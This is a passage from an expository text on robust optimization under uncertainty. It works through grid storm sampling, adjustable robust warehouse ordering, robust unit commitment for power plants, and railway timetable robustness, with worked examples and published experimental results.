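Suppose a severe storm hits the grid once in ten years on average and lasts two days. Five years of records will contain no such storm about 60 percent of the time, and drawing more scenarios from those records won't add one. If the records do contain a storm, it fills 192 consecutive 15-minute intervals, which are not independent samples. Five years of data therefore contain far less information about storms than the same number of independent intervals would.

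The guarantee allows the dispatch to fail in every storm, even if the samples are perfect. Storm intervals make up only about 0.05 percent of the total, so a dispatch that failed in all of them and nowhere else would easily meet a limit of 0.83 percent. The guarantee also counts a 10 MW shortfall the same as a 2,000 MW one. *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* therefore derives an upper bound on how badly a sampled solution can violate its constraints, as well as how often.

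*Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) recommends planning for robustness with a stress distribution instead of the raw historical one. If the operator builds scenarios in which 5 percent of the intervals are storms, 2,000 scenarios contain about 100 storms. Limiting the dispatch's failure rate to 0.83 percent on this mixture ensures that it fails in at most 17 percent of the storm intervals. This guarantee covers only storms like those the operator simulated.

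## Restocking a warehouse as demand becomes known

In the previous cases, the planner fixed the whole plan before any uncertain data arrived. A warehouse manager doesn't have to, because although this month's order is a here-and-now decision, next month's can wait until this month's sales are known. Fixing both orders in advance adds the cost of protection the manager doesn't need.

### Two shops and ten units

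Suppose two shops together need exactly 10 units, but the planner doesn't know the split. If the planner fixes the deliveries in advance, each shop must get 10 units because it may need all of them, for a total of 20. If the planner sees the first shop's demand before sending anything, the first shop gets what it needs and the second gets the rest of the 10, so the total is always 10. The uncertainty set is the same in both cases, so the extra 10 units are needed only because the planner fixed the deliveries before seeing any demand.

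The saving exists because the two demands are linked. If each shop could need anything from 0 to 10 units whatever the other needed, both might need 10, and the worst-case total would be 20 even for a planner who waited. The lecture notes *Adjustable Robust Multistage Optimization* prove a general version of this. If every constraint has its own uncertain data, and the data in one constraint don't restrict the data in another, waiting can't improve the guaranteed result of a linear program. Waiting can still lower the average cost.

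In the earlier example of ten depots, at most two of which face high demand, the budget of uncertainty did not reduce total deliveries. It does reduce them if they can wait until demand is known. Suppose each depot needs 10 units, or 15 if its demand is high. Deliveries fixed in advance total 150 units. If a central store ships after the demands are known, it never sends more than 110.

### The adjustable robust problem

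Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues (2004), in *Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, extended robust optimization to plans of this kind. Their adjustable robust counterpart is

minimize c·x subject to A(u)x + By(u) ≥ b(u) for every u in U,

where u stands for the uncertain data, x for the here-and-now decisions and y for the wait-and-see decisions. The planner chooses x as a list of numbers, but y is a function, a rule that gives a decision for every u in the set. A fixed plan is a rule that gives the same decision for every u, so the adjustable problem can never have a worse guaranteed result than the ordinary one.

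The improvement can be arbitrarily large. In an example from the lecture notes, the planner wants the smallest x for which

y ≥ ½ux + 1 and x ≥ (2 − u)y,

where u lies between 0 and some ρ below 1. If y is fixed in advance, the first constraint is hardest to meet at u = ρ and the second at u = 0. Together they require x ≥ 2y ≥ ρx + 2, so x must be at least 2/(1 − ρ). That is 20 for ρ = 0.9 and 200 for ρ = 0.99. If y can wait for u, x = 4 is always enough. The rule y = 1 + 2u meets the first constraint exactly, and (2 − u)(1 + 2u) never exceeds 3.125.

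The planner also has to state what each decision can depend on. An order placed in March can depend on sales in January and February, but not in April. This is harder to settle in a building project, because the planner's own choices partly determine which jobs finish first. The lecture notes suggest a cautious compromise, in which the decision about a job depends only on jobs that must finish before it can start.

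### Why the full problem is hard to solve

Ben-Tal and colleagues found that the adjustable problem is usually NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. It is hard because the planner has to search over functions, and a computer needs a finite list of numbers to describe each one. That list can be very long, since a polynomial of degree 10 in 20 uncertain numbers has about 30 million coefficients.

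Dynamic programming avoids this in some cases. It works backwards from the last period, recording the best order for each possible stock level. This is easy with one product, but with ten products and 100 stock levels each, it has to record an order for each of 10²⁰ combinations.

Another exception is a set with few corners. If the later decisions can depend on all the data and the coefficients on those decisions are certain, the planner needs only one decision for each corner, because any other point in the set is a weighted average of corners and the same average of the decisions works there. But a box with 24 uncertain demands has 2²⁴ corners, or about 16.8 million.

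### Straight-line rules

Ben-Tal and colleagues therefore restrict the later decisions to affine decision rules, which are straight-line functions of the data:

y(u) = y₀ + Qu.

The planner now chooses the numbers in y₀ and Q. Substituting the rule into the constraint gives

A(u)x + By₀ + BQu ≥ b(u) for every u in U.

For any choice of x, y₀ and Q, this is linear in u, so it has the same form as an ordinary robust constraint. The duality method from the cargo case then turns it into a finite linear program. The method requires B to be certain, a condition called fixed recourse, because if B depended on u, the product of B and Qu would be quadratic in u.

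The delivery rule for the two shops is affine, since the second shop gets 10 − d₁. Rules with squared terms would be more flexible, but they make the problem intractable in general when the uncertainty set is a box, even for a single constraint.

Straight-line rules don't suit yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a depot. *The decision rule approach to optimization under uncertainty* describes an alternative: prepare K complete plans in advance and use the best one when the data arrive. For the two shops, the planner can divide the first shop's possible demand into K equal ranges and prepare one plan for each. The deliveries then total 10 + 10/K units, which is 15 with two plans and 12 with five.

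### How much straight-line rules give up

Affine ordering rules based on past demand sometimes achieve the lowest possible worst-case cost. Bertsimas, Iancu and Parrilo (2010) proved this in *Optimality of Affine Policies in Multistage Robust Optimization* for a single stock level over several periods. In their problem, each period's demand lies in its own interval, each order has a lower and an upper limit, ordering costs are linear, and the cost of holding or lacking stock is convex.

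The best orders usually follow a kinked line, but a straight-line rule can do equally well in the worst case. Suppose a shop has 5 units in stock, sees demand between 0 and 10, and then orders enough to cover any shortage. The cheapest rule is to order nothing until demand exceeds 5 and then order the difference. Ordering half of demand also covers every shortage, and the largest order is still 5 units, so the worst case is no more expensive. But when demand is 5, this rule orders 2.5 units that nobody needs.

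In other problems, straight-line rules are no better than a fixed plan. Suppose there are ten pairs of shops, and demand can shift in either direction between the two shops in each pair, by at most 10 units in total across all the pairs. After seeing the shifts, the planner hires vans to move the stock. The best rule hires only the capacity each pair needs, so the total is at most 10 units. A straight-line rule must provide at least 10 units for a pair when 10 units shift in either direction, so it must also provide at least 10 when nothing shifts, because that case is halfway between the two. Over ten pairs, that is 100 units of capacity even when no stock has to move, the same as in the fixed plan.

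Bertsimas and Goyal (2012) proved that the gap can also be large when the uncertain numbers are nonnegative requirements, such as demands. With m requirements, the worst-case cost of the best affine rule can be close to √m times that of the best rule of any kind. They also proved that affine rules are optimal if the uncertainty set is a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in any number of dimensions.

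Their second result suggests a remedy for the van problem. The planner can record each shift as two nonnegative numbers, one for a shift to the left and one for a shift to the right. The possible values of these 20 numbers then fill a simplex, and the affine rule "hire the shift to the left plus the shift to the right" never needs more than 10 units. As a function of the original data, this rule is piecewise linear, with straight pieces that meet at kinks. *Commitment and Dispatch of Heat and Power Units via Affinely Adjustable Robust Optimization* (Zugno, Morales and Madsen, 2015) compares linear and piecewise-linear rules for heat and power plants around Copenhagen.

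### The warehouse experiment

Ben-Tal and colleagues (2004) illustrated their method with a warehouse that three factories supply over 24 periods. Heslenfeld re-ran this experiment in a 2021 bachelor's thesis, *Optimal "here-and-now" decisions in multi-stage robust optimisation*. Forecast demand starts at 1,000 units per period, rises to 1,500 in period 7 and falls to 500 in period 19. True demand may differ from the forecast by up to a given percentage in every period. A unit costs 1, 1.5 or 2 depending on the factory, multiplied by a seasonal factor that rises and falls with the forecast. Each factory can make up to 567 units per period and 13,600 in total. The stock must stay between 500 and 2,000 units. Heslenfeld assumes a starting stock of 1,250 and reports that the 2004 paper doesn't give one.

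A fixed plan fails here even when forecast errors are small. Its orders don't react to demand, so the errors of all past periods accumulate in the stock level. Forecast demand totals 24,000 units. If errors can reach 1 percent, the final stock can be up to 240 units above or below its planned level, a range of 480. The stock limits leave a range of 1,500, so no fixed plan can guarantee staying within them once errors can exceed 3.125 percent. With errors of up to 5 percent, the range is too wide by period 12, and with errors of up to 20 percent, by period 4. The tolerable error depends on the storage space. *Robust Production*, a software tutorial based on the same example, allows between 300 and 10,000 units of stock, and there the range would fit until errors reached about 20 percent.

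A planner who lets orders depend on past demand can correct each error afterwards. In Heslenfeld's version, the order for a period depends on the demand in all earlier periods. The affine rules for the three factories have 900 coefficients, compared with 72 numbers in a fixed plan. With errors of 20 percent in the busiest period, the demand not yet seen varies over a range of 600 units, which the warehouse can absorb. Together, the factories can deliver only 1,701 units per period, so some corrections take more than one period.

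The table compares Heslenfeld's worst-case costs with the cost under perfect foresight, which comes from solving the same linear program with every demand known in advance and at the top of its range. This is the most expensive case for a planner with perfect foresight, because if demand were lower, the planner could keep at least as much stock, within the limit of 2,000, without producing more in any period.

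| Largest demand error | Adjustable plan, worst case | Perfect foresight, highest demand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,074 | 32,074 | 0 |
| 2 percent | 33,099 | 33,070 | 0.1 percent |
| 5 percent | 34,642 | 34,570 | 0.2 percent |
| 10 percent | 37,258 | 37,070 | 0.5 percent |
| 20 percent | 42,569 | 42,160 | 1.0 percent |
| 25 percent | 45,259 | 44,730 | 1.2 percent |

At 20 percent uncertainty, the price of robustness is 33 percent of the nominal cost, but hardly any of it arises because the planner doesn't know demand in advance. A planner who knew that demand would be 20 percent higher than forecast would still pay 31 percent more than the nominal cost. Most of the extra units would have to come from the most expensive factory, whose output would rise from about 1,400 to 4,700 units.

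The table also shows that, at an error level of 20 percent, any other rule could lower the worst-case cost of the affine rules by at most about 1 percent, because no rule can do better than perfect foresight. The result of Bertsimas, Iancu and Parrilo doesn't cover this case, because each factory has a limit on its total output.

With errors of 2 percent, a fixed plan still exists and costs about 33,200, only 0.3 percent more than the worst case of the adjustable plan. With errors of 5 percent, no fixed plan exists, so the small difference in cost at 2 percent understates the benefit of waiting to see demand.

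### The same guarantee at different average costs

According to *The impact of the existence of multiple adjustable robust solutions*, a later note on the same warehouse, many sets of rules share the lowest worst-case cost, but their average costs differ by up to 21.9 percent. For a single course of demand, the difference can reach 59.4 percent. A solver that minimizes only the worst case can return any of these sets, so a comparison based on average cost may depend on which one it found.

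Gorissen and colleagues describe a remedy by Iancu and Trichakis. After finding the lowest possible worst-case cost, the planner solves the problem a second time to find, among the plans that achieve it, the one that costs least if demand matches the forecast.

Gorissen and colleagues also point out that planners can react to new data without decision rules, by solving an ordinary robust problem, carrying out only the first period's decisions, and solving it again with updated data the next period. This sometimes gives better results than an adjustable plan. In the warehouse, however, if errors could reach 20 percent, the first of these problems would have no solution unless the manager planned at most three periods ahead. A manager can avoid this by re-solving the adjustable problem every period, using the affine rules only to check that today's order leaves enough room for later corrections.

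### Late and inaccurate information

Waiting helps only if the information arrives in time. Each warehouse order depends on demand up to the previous period, so one period's demand is always unknown. If data or deliveries took one period longer, the manager would have to cover two unknown periods. With errors of 20 percent around the peak, total demand over those two periods could vary by about 1,190 units, which fits within the 1,500 units between the stock limits. With a delay of two periods, demand over the three unknown periods could vary by about 1,790 units, and no rule could keep the stock within its limits.

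Agrochemical companies face this difficulty. In *Decision support for sales and operations planning under asymmetric power*, Löffel, Fleischmann and colleagues (2026) describe the industry's long supply chain lead times and farmers' seasonal, uncertain demand, and study how one company aligns its sales and supply chain functions.

Errors in the observed data have a similar effect. Suppose the first shop's reported demand may be wrong by up to 1 unit in either direction. If the planner trusts the report and it is off by 1 unit, one shop will be a unit short. To be safe, the planner has to send each shop 1 unit more than the report suggests, which brings the total to 12 units. This is still far below the 20 units of the fixed plan, but if the error could be as large as 5 units, the total would be 20 again, and waiting for the report would save nothing.

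## Committing power plants a day ahead

A grid operator decides today which power plants will run tomorrow, without knowing tomorrow's demand or wind, because large plants take hours to start and often have to keep running for hours after that. The operator therefore has less room for correction than a warehouse manager, who can usually make up for ordering too little one month by ordering more the next. Lorca, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Multistage Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Unit Commitment Problem*, call this unit commitment problem the most critical daily task in running a large power system.

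A commitment plan lists which plants are on in each hour. Each plant has a start-up cost, a no-load cost for running at all, and a cost per unit of electricity. While a plant is on, its output must stay between a minimum and a maximum and can change only by a limited amount per hour, its ramp rate. Total output must match demand in every hour without overloading any transmission line. The uncertain quantity is the net load, demand minus wind and solar output. Wind forecasts are a large part of the difficulty because their errors grow quickly beyond about six hours ahead.

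The on/off decisions are here-and-now decisions, and the output levels are wait-and-see decisions. The sampled dispatch on the synthetic Texas grid covered only output levels and took as given which plants were running.

Operators have traditionally planned for the forecast and required the running plants to keep a certain amount of spare capacity, called a reserve. Pandžić, Dvorkin and colleagues (2015), in *Toward Cost-Efficient and Reliable Unit Commitment Under Uncertainty*, object that such rules are ad hoc and don't weigh the cost of reserve against its benefit. The spare capacity may also be stuck behind a transmission line that is already full.

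Suppose demand in one hour tomorrow is expected to be 900 MWh but could reach 1,000. Plant A is already running and can supply 900 MWh at $20 per MWh. Plant B costs $2,000 to start and $30 per MWh, and needs a day's notice. Plant C can start within minutes but costs $100 per MWh.

| Decision today | Cost if demand is 900 MWh | Cost if demand is 1,000 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Leave B off | $18,000 | $28,000 |
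| Start B | $20,000 | $23,000 |

A planner who trusts the forecast leaves B off. A robust planner starts B because that lowers the worst-case cost by $5,000, though it costs $2,000 more if the forecast is right. A planner who uses stochastic programming needs a probability for high demand, and starts B only if that probability is above 2/7.

### The two-stage robust model

Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem*, applied robust optimization to this choice. Three of the five worked at ISO New England, which operates the grid in the six New England states. In the notation of Lorca and colleagues, the model is

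minimize F(x) + max over d in D of [ min over p in Ω(x, d) of c(p) ], with x in X.

Here x is the on/off plan, X contains the plans that respect each plant's minimum running and resting times, and F(x) is the start-up and no-load cost. The vector d gives the net load at every location and hour, D is the uncertainty set, p gives the plants' outputs, Ω(x, d) contains the outputs that the plan and the network allow, and c(p) is their cost. The innermost step finds the cheapest dispatch for a given net load, the middle step finds the net load for which that dispatch costs the most, and the outer step picks the plan with the lowest total cost in that worst case. The outputs can respond to the net load in any way, whereas the warehouse example used straight-line rules.

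The uncertainty set uses a budget of the same kind as in the cargo problem. In each hour, the load at location j lies within d̂ⱼ of its forecast d̄ⱼ, and

Σ |dⱼ − d̄ⱼ| / d̂ⱼ ≤ Δ.

Here Δ is the budget and N is the number of loads. Independent errors partly cancel, so the budget naturally scales with √N. Lorca and colleagues therefore write it as Γ√N, although in their version the intervals also widen as Γ grows.

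### Searching for the worst case

The set contains infinitely many net loads, so the solver finds the bad ones in a loop. It first finds the best plan given the bad net loads found so far. It then holds that plan fixed and searches the set for the net load that would cost the most. If that cost is higher than estimated in the first step, the solver adds this information and returns to the first step.

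In the example with three plants, the solver might use only the forecast in the first round and leave B off, for a predicted cost of $18,000. The search then finds that demand of 1,000 MWh would raise the cost to $28,000. In the second round the solver includes this case and starts B. No demand in the set now costs more to meet than the predicted $23,000, so the loop ends.

Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues used Benders decomposition, in which the search for a bad net load returns a linear lower bound on the dispatch cost of any on/off plan. A later method, column-and-constraint generation, returns the bad net load itself, with a new set of output variables for it. Pandžić and colleagues note that the later method reaches the same solution in fewer rounds.

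Finding the worst case is the hard part. Duality turns the cheapest-dispatch problem into a maximization over prices, as it did with the protection function in the cargo problem. The solver now has to choose prices and net loads together, and because the objective multiplies one by the other, it can have many local maxima. The true worst case is always at a corner of the set, but if each hour has ten corners, a 24-hour day has 10²⁴ combinations.

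Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues searched for the worst-case net load with outer approximation, a heuristic. Ye and Li warn in *Robust Security-Constrained Unit Commitment and Dispatch with Recourse Cost Requirement* that such heuristics can stop at a local peak. The plan may then fail for a net load in the set that the search missed, which would undermine the main advantage of robust planning over planning with a few scenarios.

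### The New England experiment

Bertsimas, Litvinov and colleagues tested the model on the New England system, with 312 generating units and 174 uncertain loads. They compared it with the usual practice of planning for the forecast and holding extra reserves. After fixing each plan, they dispatched the plants against two sets of 1,000 simulated load samples and charged $5,000 for every MWh of unmet demand.

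The robust plans saved the most, up to 5.48 percent of total cost, when the budget was near the square root of the number of loads, which is about 13 for 174 loads. The standard deviation of dispatch costs was also about 8 to 14 times higher with the reserve method. A plan that occasionally runs short has very uneven costs because a single shortage of 100 MWh adds $500,000 to a day's bill.

The best budget was much smaller than a probability guarantee would require. For 174 uncertain numbers, the binomial bound from the cargo problem requires a budget of about 32 to keep the violation probability at or below 1 percent. If the loads were equal in size, with independent errors spread uniformly over their intervals, total demand would exceed the level covered by a budget of 13 in about 4 percent of hours. That can be acceptable because a net load outside the set doesn't necessarily cause a shortage.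 The running plants may have spare capacity, and the operator can sometimes start a fast plant. Beyond some point, further protection costs more than the shortages it prevents.

The experiment covers one winter day with simulated loads. A different budget could work better on a mild spring day with strong wind, when the risk may be too much power at night instead of too little in the evening. The square-root rule also depends on errors largely cancelling, so a budget of 13 would be too small if a cold front raised demand everywhere at once.

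The experiment shows that the robust model can beat a reserve rule, which uses no information about how likely different loads are, but not how it would compare with stochastic programming, which minimizes the average cost over a list of scenarios.

### Against stochastic programming

Pandžić and colleagues made that comparison on a standard test system with 19 added wind farms. The conventional plants had a capacity of 10,215 MW, and demand peaked at 7,540 MW. The 20 cases combined wind energy shares from 10 to 50 percent with two wind patterns and two sets of plant characteristics.

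Pandžić and colleagues generated 1,000 scenarios for each wind farm. The stochastic model used only ten of them, because its computing time rises quickly with the number of scenarios. The robust model used the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of all 1,000 in each hour, and for the main comparison its budget allowed all 19 farms to reach their limits at once. The third method, interval unit commitment, minimizes the cost at the forecast but requires the running plants to cope with a jump from one end of the range to the other from one hour to the next. They also proposed an improved version that limits the jumps to the biggest hourly change in the scenarios.

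They then simulated about 1,900 to 2,200 wind outcomes for each plan. The operator could adjust output and start more plants where time allowed. Each MWh of unmet demand cost $10,000, twice the New England figure.

| Method | Average extra cost over stochastic | Largest extra cost | Average saving in computing time | Unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved interval | 2.0 percent | 4.8 percent | 53 percent | in some cases |
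| Robust, full budget | 3.5 percent | 8.3 percent | 93 percent | none |
| Interval | 11.8 percent | 39 percent | 41 percent | none |

The stochastic plans cost the least on average, but their costs varied the most and they left some demand unmet at nearly every level of wind. The robust plans always met demand and took a small fraction of the time to compute, but they kept more plants running, so they wasted more wind power when the wind pattern was unfavourable. The extra cost of robustness rose with the share of wind, from at most 0.8 percent at a 10 percent share to at most 1.2 percent at a 20 percent share.

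This doesn't contradict the New England result, because here the robust model had the largest possible budget instead of a tuned one, and it was compared with a stronger method than a reserve rule. When Pandžić and colleagues reduced the budget, the cost of the robust plan fell until the budget was about 8 of the 19 farms, then rose as the budget shrank further. With the lowest-cost budget, the robust plan beat the improved interval method in two cases, but in one of them it left demand unmet more often and in larger amounts.

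The square root of 19 is 4.4, so the best budget was almost twice what the New England rule suggests. The two experiments differ in the source of the uncertainty, the width of the intervals and the price of a shortage, and any of these could explain the gap. Pandžić and colleagues found no systematic way to choose the cheapest budget before solving the problem. An operator can still simulate several budgets, as they did, and reuse the best one on similar days.

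The width of the intervals needs as much care as the budget. In a study of heat and power plants around Copenhagen, Zugno and colleagues found that widening the intervals stopped helping at about three standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, intervals of that width contain 99.7 percent of them, so a wider set mostly adds cases that almost never occur.

### Minimizing the forecast cost instead of the worst case

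Ye and Li think the robust model's objective is too conservative for a real market, because it minimizes the cost of a worst case that will almost certainly not happen. They also object that the model's only usable result is the on/off plan. A day-ahead market needs planned output levels too, because most US markets derive their local electricity prices from them and plant owners use them to arrange supplies such as natural gas.

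Their alternative minimizes the cost at the forecast and uses the uncertainty set only for the constraints. Every net load in the set must have a feasible adjustment p̂ of the planned output p, and the adjustment may not cost more than a cap that the operator chooses:

c·(p̂ − p) ≤ c_r.

In the example with three plants, leaving B off costs $18,000 at the forecast, and an extra 100 MWh from plant C would cost $10,000. The planner can therefore leave B off under a cap of $10,000, but under a cap of $5,000 the cheapest choice is to start B, which raises the forecast cost to $20,000.

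Raising the cap can therefore lower the forecast cost but never increase it, and past some point it has no effect. Ye and Li suggest that the operator solve the problem for several caps in parallel and choose from the resulting curve. They compare the cap, which is in dollars, to today's reserve requirement, which is in megawatts. The operator still has to choose a set, but the set's size no longer has to control both the plan's safety and its cost.

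Ye and Li also simplify the timing. They require each adjustment to be reachable from the planned output for that hour, but they don't check that the plants can move from one hour's adjusted output to the next. They argue that operators usually learn of deviations several hours ahead and so have time to return to the plan in between. Skipping this check lets them split much of the search for the worst case into separate hours, which avoids the 10²⁴ combinations.

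### Learning the net load one hour at a time

A less visible flaw of the two-stage model is that its dispatch responds to the net load of the whole day, as if the operator learned all 24 hours at midnight. In practice, the output at 9 a.m. can depend only on what has happened by 9 a.m.

Lorca and colleagues use an example of two towns, A and B, to show how much this can matter. Each town has one plant, which starts at 12 units of output and can change by at most 1 unit per hour. The line between the towns carries at most 1 unit. In the first hour, each town needs 12 units. In the second, the towns need 25 units in total, and each needs between 10 and 15.

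If the operator knows the second hour's demand in advance, a solution always exists. Suppose town A will need 15 units in that hour and town B 10. Plant A produces 13 units in the first hour and 14 in the second, while plant B produces 11 in both. The line carries 1 unit from A to B in the first hour and 1 unit back in the second. If the towns' needs are swapped, the same plan works with the plants swapped.

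An operator who doesn't know which town will need more can't prepare for both cases. If town A needs 15 units, plant A must produce at least 14, so it must already be producing 13 in the first hour. If town B needs 15, plant B must already be producing 13. Preparing for both would mean producing 26 units in the first hour, when the towns need only 24. The plan is feasible in the two-stage model, but it can fail on the day.

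The model's error is in how much the operator knows when choosing the first hour's output. A larger uncertainty set would not be the right remedy, because the set already contains both cases. Ye and Li's version would reject this plan, because no single planned output for the second hour is within 1 unit of both 11 and 14, the levels plant A may have to reach.

Lorca and colleagues correct the flaw with a multistage model, in which each hour's output depends only on net loads up to that hour. To keep the problem solvable, they set output by straight-line rules, like those for the warehouse. Letting every plant respond to each of the 174 loads in the current and all earlier hours would take about 16 million coefficients for a system the size of New England's, which is far too many. If each plant responded only to total net load in the current hour, the rules would need only 7,488.

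They call these shortened rules simplified affine policies. Even with these rules, converting every robust constraint by duality would produce an enormous problem. So they start with a few net loads, solve the problem, look for constraints that some other net load in the set would violate, and add only those.

They tested the model on a standard 118-bus system and a real 2,736-bus system, and report that it can do significantly better than both planning for the forecast and the two-stage robust model, in both cost and reliability. The gain comes when ramp rates are tight and net load varies a lot. If every plant could change its output instantly, output in one hour would not limit output in the next, and knowing net load in advance would not help.

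The multistage plan also provides a dispatch rule for the next day, since its straight-line rules specify how each plant should respond to the net load. As in the warehouse example, straight-line rules can be more expensive than the best possible response, so Ye and Li avoid them.

### Errors that move together

A budget limits how many loads can deviate from the forecast, but not which ones. Suppose two neighbouring wind farms can each produce up to 10 MW more or less than forecast, and the same weather usually affects both. A budget of 1 allows for a total shortfall of 10 MW, but on a typical bad day the shortfall is 20 MW. A budget of 2 covers that day, but it also covers the rare case in which one farm produces 10 MW too little while its neighbour produces 10 MW too much, which could overload a line.

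*Risk-Aware Security-Constrained Unit Commitment* (2023) describes a set built with principal component analysis, which finds how past errors tend to move together. For the two farms, the set would be long in the direction where both fall short and narrow in the direction where their errors differ. The model plans for the day-ahead payments plus a robust estimate of the extra payments consumers may face when real-time conditions differ. In tests on data from New York's grid operator, it protected consumers from high costs under adverse conditions.

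Errors are also linked over time. Lorca and colleagues' set gives each hour its own budget, so net load may go from the top of its range to the bottom within an hour. Requiring the plants to follow such jumps is expensive, as the interval method's extra cost of 11.8 percent shows. The improved interval method kept the same limits on wind output but ruled out jumps larger than any in the scenarios, which cut the extra cost to 2.0 percent. For example, if a wind farm's upper limit for the second hour is 50 MW and the largest hourly rise in any scenario is 10 MW, the other plants need to handle a rise from 40 to 50 MW, but not one from the bottom of the farm's range to 50 MW.

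A set can also change with the forecast. Pandžić and colleagues took their limits from scenarios for that day, so the range was wide in hours when the scenarios differed a lot and narrow when they were similar. With a fixed interval, such as 10 percent on either side of the forecast, operators reserve too much on calm, predictable days and too little when a storm front may arrive at noon or at six. For dispatch, Lorca and Sun developed dynamic uncertainty sets, which model how wind output is related across locations and hours.

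### What grid operators use

The research has influenced journals more than day-ahead schedules. INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, gave the 2013 paper second place in its 2015 award for the best energy publication (ISO New England, *ISO-NE's research recognized internationally by INFORMS*, 2015). The multistage paper won the award in 2017 (ISO New England, *ISO-NE employees recognized with INFORMS award*, 2017).

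ISO New England did use the method, but for a narrower task. *ISO New England Develops Innovative Computer Modeling Application*, published by ESIG, an industry group that works on integrating energy systems, gives the operator's own account of the 2013 model and its savings. According to that account, the operator was putting the method into practice as part of its do-not-exceed limits.

A do-not-exceed limit is the highest output that a wind farm may reach without endangering the rest of the grid. Suppose a farm should produce 200 MW in the next interval, and the running plants can reduce their output by 80 MW in that time. The farm may then produce up to 280 MW, or up to 260 MW if that is all its transmission line can carry. The operator has already chosen which plants to run, and looks for the largest range of wind output that those plants can absorb. Wang and colleagues similarly fixed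 the targets for a portfolio and found the largest uncertainty set for which a portfolio could still meet them.

This use avoids the hardest objections to the robust schedule. The operator doesn't have to choose a budget, because the capabilities of the plants determine the size of the set. The operator can also enforce the limit, since a wind farm can reduce its output on instruction. Demand above the forecast and shortages of wind are harder to correct.

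*Adaptive Pricing in Unit Commitment Under Load and Capacity Uncertainty* (2023) reports that most energy markets still commit plants using deterministic approaches, which plan for a single forecast. Pricing is one obstacle to changing this, because a market has to charge someone for a plant that runs only as a precaution, and prices based on the forecast don't include that cost. Pandžić and colleagues add that the techniques for speeding up stochastic and robust models can make settlement and pricing ambiguous and can cause numerical problems, which grid operators were investigating at the time.

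## Running trains on time without padding every journey

A timetable, like the on/off schedule for power plants, is a here-and-now decision, because planners publish it long before they know which trains will be delayed. Only the running times are uncertain, so the robust counterpart is easy to write down and solve. But the timetables it produces are too slow to publish, so researchers turned to weaker kinds of protection.

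### Why strict protection fails

Liebchen, Lübbecke and colleagues, in *The Concept of Recoverable Robustness, Linear Programming Recovery, and Railway Applications*, start from a simple timetabling problem. The planner sets a time πᵢ for each arrival and departure. An activity, such as driving to the next station, stopping there or changing trains, leads from event i to event j. It takes at least tᵢⱼ minutes and involves wᵢⱼ passengers. The best timetable minimizes total planned travel time:

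minimize Σ wᵢⱼ(πⱼ − πᵢ) subject to πⱼ − πᵢ ≥ tᵢⱼ for every activity.

Now suppose that any driving or stopping activity may take Δ minutes longer, but at most one does so on any day. As with the ten depots, this limit doesn't change a strict plan, because each activity is the delayed one in some scenario. Every driving or stopping constraint becomes πⱼ − πᵢ ≥ tᵢⱼ + Δ, as if all the activities were late together.

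Suppose a train runs over ten sections of 20 minutes each, with stops too short to matter. On any day, at most one section takes 5 minutes longer. The strict timetable allows 25 minutes for every section, so the journey takes 250 minutes instead of 200, a price of robustness of 25 percent, even though the train never loses more than 5 minutes.

A smaller uncertainty set doesn't reduce the padding in a strict timetable, because the strict model never lets a train run late and catch up. In *An Empirical Analysis of Robustness Concepts for Timetabling*, Goerigk and Schöbel (2010) compare a set in which bad weather slows all trains with one in which only k activities run late, and both lead to the same strict timetable.

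### Light robustness

Strict robustness fixes the protection and accepts whatever it costs. Light robustness, which Fischetti and Monaci introduced, fixes the cost and buys as much protection as fits. Let z* be the total travel time of the nominal timetable, δ the largest acceptable increase, Δᵢⱼ the buffer the planner would like for an activity, and γᵢⱼ the part of that buffer that is missing. The problem is then

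minimize Σ γᵢⱼ subject to

- Σ wᵢⱼ(πⱼ − πᵢ) ≤ (1 + δ)z*,
- πⱼ − πᵢ ≥ tᵢⱼ,
- πⱼ − πᵢ ≥ tᵢⱼ + Δᵢⱼ − γᵢⱼ, with γᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

The second condition keeps the timetable workable on a day without delays. In a lecture on the method, Cacchiani (2023) says the planner has to specify a protection level for each activity and the maximum loss of nominal efficiency.

With a cap of 5 percent, the train in the example gets 10 of the 50 minutes of buffer it would ideally have. The missing buffer is 40 minutes wherever the 10 minutes go, so the plain sum is the same for good and bad placements, even though the placement matters. The table adds up how late the train is at its ten stops, assuming that the 5-minute delay is equally likely on each section.

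| Where the 10 minutes of buffer go | Average total lateness over ten stops |
|---|---|
| No buffer at all | 27.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes on each of the first two sections | 18 minutes |
| 1 minute on every section | 9 minutes |
| 5 minutes on the fourth and on the seventh section | 7.5 minutes |

The planner therefore has to weight the missing buffers too. A natural choice is to weight each section by the number of stops a delay there would affect, which is 10 for the first section and 1 for the last. If the train loses time on every section, and no buffer is longer than the delay on its section, the weighted sum equals the total lateness. If the train loses time on only one section, the same weights put all the buffer at the start, which is the worst of the three placements in the table.

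### Four methods on Italian timetables

Fischetti, Salvagnin and Zanette (2007), in *Fast Approaches to Improve the Robustness of a Railway Timetable*, tested light robustness on four lines of the Italian railway company Trenitalia, with 33 to 127 trains each. They started from a nearly optimal nominal timetable and kept the order of the trains. Each method could then change the trains' times as long as total profit fell by no more than a set percentage. A train's profit falls when it starts at a different time than its operator requested or takes longer.

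Their benchmark, the "fat" model, is a stochastic program that contains a separate copy of the timetable for each of 50 delay scenarios and minimizes the average delay. The "slim" model has one timetable and adds up the delays that each section fails to absorb in 400 scenarios. They ran it once with equal weights and once with larger weights on early sections. Light robustness uses no scenarios. They ran it with the same larger weights and enough protection to absorb an exponentially distributed delay half the time.

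They then simulated each timetable with random extra running times that averaged 5 percent. Trains could not leave early, be cancelled or change order. The table shows the average delay in minutes, totalled over all arrivals and departures on the four lines.

| Largest loss of profit | Fat | Slim, equal weights | Slim, early sections weighted | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 49,628 | 50,577 | 49,887 | 50,346 |
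| 1 percent | 46,537 | 48,718 | 47,116 | 47,501 |
| 5 percent | 40,041 | 44,379 | 40,512 | 41,765 |
| 10 percent | 34,762 | 40,448 | 35,398 | 37,398 |
| 20 percent | 27,235 | 34,019 | 28,072 | 31,429 |
| Computing time per cap | about 3 hours | about 14 minutes | about 22 minutes | about 3 seconds |

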